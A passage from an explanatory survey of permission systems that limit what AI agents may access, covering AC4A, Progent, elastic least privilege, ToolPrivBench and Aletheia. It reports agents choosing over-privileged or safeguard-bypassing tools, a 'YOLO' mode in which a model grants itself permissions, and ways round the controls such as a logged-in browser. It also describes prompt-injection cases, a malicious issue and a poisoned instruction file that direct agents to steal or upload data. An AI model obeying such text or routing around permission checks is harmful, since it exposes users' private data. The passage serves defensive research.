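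This works only if someone has mapped the page correctly. Any part of a page that the file doesn't mention stays visible, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Sharma and Grossman accept this because most elements, such as headings and menus, contain nothing private. But if a redesign adds a panel of upcoming appointments, the agent could read it until somebody updates the file. If the function for an API reports that a call needs only January when it actually reads into February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit.

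When AC4A refuses an access, it can have the agent ask the user for permission or look for a way around the restricted data. A model can also draft the missing permission for the user to approve. In "YOLO" mode, the model grants the permission itself and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a record of what happened.

| | Progent | MiniScope | AC4A |
|---|---|---|---|
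| What it limits | Tools and their arguments | Scopes, each covering a group of tool calls | Parts of an application's data and the actions allowed on them |
| Who proposes the permissions | A model that reads the request and later results | A solver that reads the agent's plan | The user or a model |
| Attack success | 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo; 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB | Not part of the evaluation | No rate; demonstrated in two case studies |
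| Task completion | About the same as without Progent | Not part of the evaluation | No rate |
| Prompts | 6% of policy updates would need approval | Confirmation rate of 18% to 60% in simulation | No rate |

### Elastic least privilege

These systems allow or block actions, but they don't indicate to the agent which permitted actions are riskier. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", which penalizes an agent for holding extra permissions.

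The agent always holds a small *baseline* of permissions. It can request more from an *envelope* that its owner defined in advance. A *ceiling* rules out some operations and combinations, including the three-part combination in Meta's Rule of Two. Each extra permission is a *lease* that expires, and each minute of the lease uses up some of a *budget* that gradually refills. If the budget runs out, the agent goes back to its baseline. A separate program called the issuer enforces all of this.

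The suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. A multiplier raises the price as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the fraction of that combination the session already has, then

*s* = 1/(1 − φ),

and the cost per minute is *s* times the total weight of the extra permissions. In the paper's example, a coding agent reads public issues on GitHub. Strangers can write these, so its session already has one of the three forbidden properties. This gives the following prices:

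| Extra permissions | Weight | Properties in the session | *s* | Units per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read public code | 1 | Untrusted text | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Read one private repository | 1 | Untrusted text, private data | 3 | 3 |
| Read and write public code | 1 + 3 = 4 | Untrusted text, outside channel | 3 | 12 |
| Administer a public repository | 9 | Untrusted text, outside channel | 3 | 27 |

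The last row assumes an owner who allows administrative changes, which the paper's example forbids. An agent with all three properties would have φ = 1 and an infinite price, so the issuer refuses.

Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build. It could request read and write access together for 20 minutes, which would use 12 × 20 = 240 units. Or it could read the code for six minutes, using 9 units, and request write access only once it understands the problem. A surcharge for repeated requests raises the rate for the next six minutes to 14 units a minute, or about 84 units. The second approach uses 93 units in total, and the agent can write for only six minutes.

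In another example, a malicious issue contains instructions to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The ceiling blocks it from publishing the code, which would complete the forbidden combination. Giving up its access to the private code doesn't lift the block, because the issuer records what the session has already read.

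The budget does less to prevent harm than the ceiling. In the example it holds 600 units and refills by 5 a minute, so an agent starting with a full budget can use at most 900 units in an hour. Without the surcharge, that would cover access to five private repositories for the whole hour. An agent may need only seconds to copy each one, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the ceiling forbid irreversible actions or that each one require approval.

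The scheme also requires every route to the data to pass through the issuer. An agent with a browser logged in to GitHub can avoid the prices and limits entirely. The ceiling can also block legitimate work. For example, a developer who wants the agent to move private code into a public repository would have to approve an exception.

Parkinson and colleagues present a simulation with parameters they chose for illustration, and nobody has yet tested the full design. They don't know whether agents would respond to the prices, ignore them or save units by leaving tasks unfinished. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) examines a simpler version without the budget or leases.

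### Whether agents economise on privilege

The best evidence on what agents do unprompted comes from ToolPrivBench, the benchmark of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. Each scenario offers six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are ordinary, and the others have broader access, change more than necessary or bypass a safeguard. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that human reviewers removed scenarios in which an ordinary tool wasn't sufficient. The models therefore had no practical need for the riskier tools.

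In the main test, the first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call would work. The results therefore count both models that chose a risky tool immediately and models that gave up on a safer one too soon. They may overstate how often agents choose risky tools when everything works, but temporary errors are common enough that switching to a risky tool after one is a realistic weakness.

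Training can improve these choices. Tu and Tu trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks that involved terminal commands and MCP tools. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of risk, such as changing data, reading secrets and having effects that outlast the task. For each kind, the excess was

max(highest score during the task − score the task required, 0).

The model earned rewards for completing tasks with sufficient evidence and lost them for doing more than the task required, making forbidden reads or attempting blocked actions. For example, if the user asked only for a suggested fix, editing the file counted as doing too much, even if the edit was correct.

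On 500 tasks kept out of training, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, while the share that succeeded but used excessive authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. By these figures, about 30 of the 34 percentage points gained came from completing more tasks and only about 4 from avoiding excessive authority. But among completed tasks, the share with excessive authority fell substantially, from about 6.6% to 0.8%.

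The result probably overstates the model's performance somewhat, because Tu and Tu trained the model three times with different random starting points and chose the best version using 206 of the 500 test tasks. That version succeeded safely on 97.63% of those 206 tasks, compared with about 86% for the other two. Tu and Tu stress that training doesn't replace permission checks or a sandbox, since a model that usually behaves well can still take a harmful action.

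### Removing permissions one at a time

Another way to find out whether a task needs a permission is to run the task again without it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the instruction files that coding agents read when they start work on a project. An attacker who can edit such a file can give the agent malicious instructions.

In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function. The project's instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer first. The upload needs three permissions: to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other computer. Aletheia works as follows:

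1. A model turns the instructions into a list of permissions.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that grants all of them.
3. Aletheia restores the project, removes one permission and has the agent try again with the same instructions. It repeats this for each permission.
4. If the finished code passes the same tests with and without a permission, Aletheia marks that permission as unnecessary and the file as suspicious.

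The renamed function works without the upload, so Aletheia flags the file. In the evaluation, it detected all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. Each file took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22 to check.

This method suits work that software can repeat and test automatically. It would be much harder to apply to an assistant that takes actions it can't undo, such as sending an email. Removing permissions one at a time can also give the wrong result. If an agent can download a component from either of two servers, the task still works when only one connection is removed, so the test would mark both as unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them.

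### Effort, formal rules and false denials

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control what agents may do. They looked for low user effort, rules with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, which gives the same answer every time because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Twelve proposals reduced user effort, eleven had formal rules, and twelve had deterministic enforcement, but none had all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, though most of the commercial products they tested allow this.

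Michael and Roesner credit both Progent and MiniScope with formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but not with low effort. Progent arguably takes less effort than this suggests, because a model can write its rules and the user can let it accept every change. But then a model decides what the agent may do, and only the enforcement of that decision is deterministic. AC4A takes less effort because users can describe permissions in plain language, but they don't count its enforcement as deterministic because it depends on application-supplied functions that could use AI.

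A system can also enforce its rules perfectly and still refuse something the user needs. An evaluation that counts only blocked attacks will miss these false denials.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with free access and then with strict limits on network access, files and administrator rights. Under the limits, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%.

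Seven of the tasks were impossible under the restrictions, which could account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss. The rest of Claude Sonnet 5's loss came from tasks that were still possible. The benchmark's own solution worked unchanged for 50 of the 82 possible tasks, and the researchers wrote one that complied with the limits for the other 32. The agents learned of the limits only through errors. All the tasks had the same restrictions, so permissions chosen for each task might cause a smaller loss.

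Narrow rules can still block legitimate tasks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a rule that let an agent pay only people on a list of known payees. Task completion fell from 100% to 80% because the rule blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The two models tested had already resisted every attack without the rule, although it did block some calls they made on the attacker's behalf. A tenant whose first rent payment fails because of the rule may well remove it instead of adding the landlord to the list.
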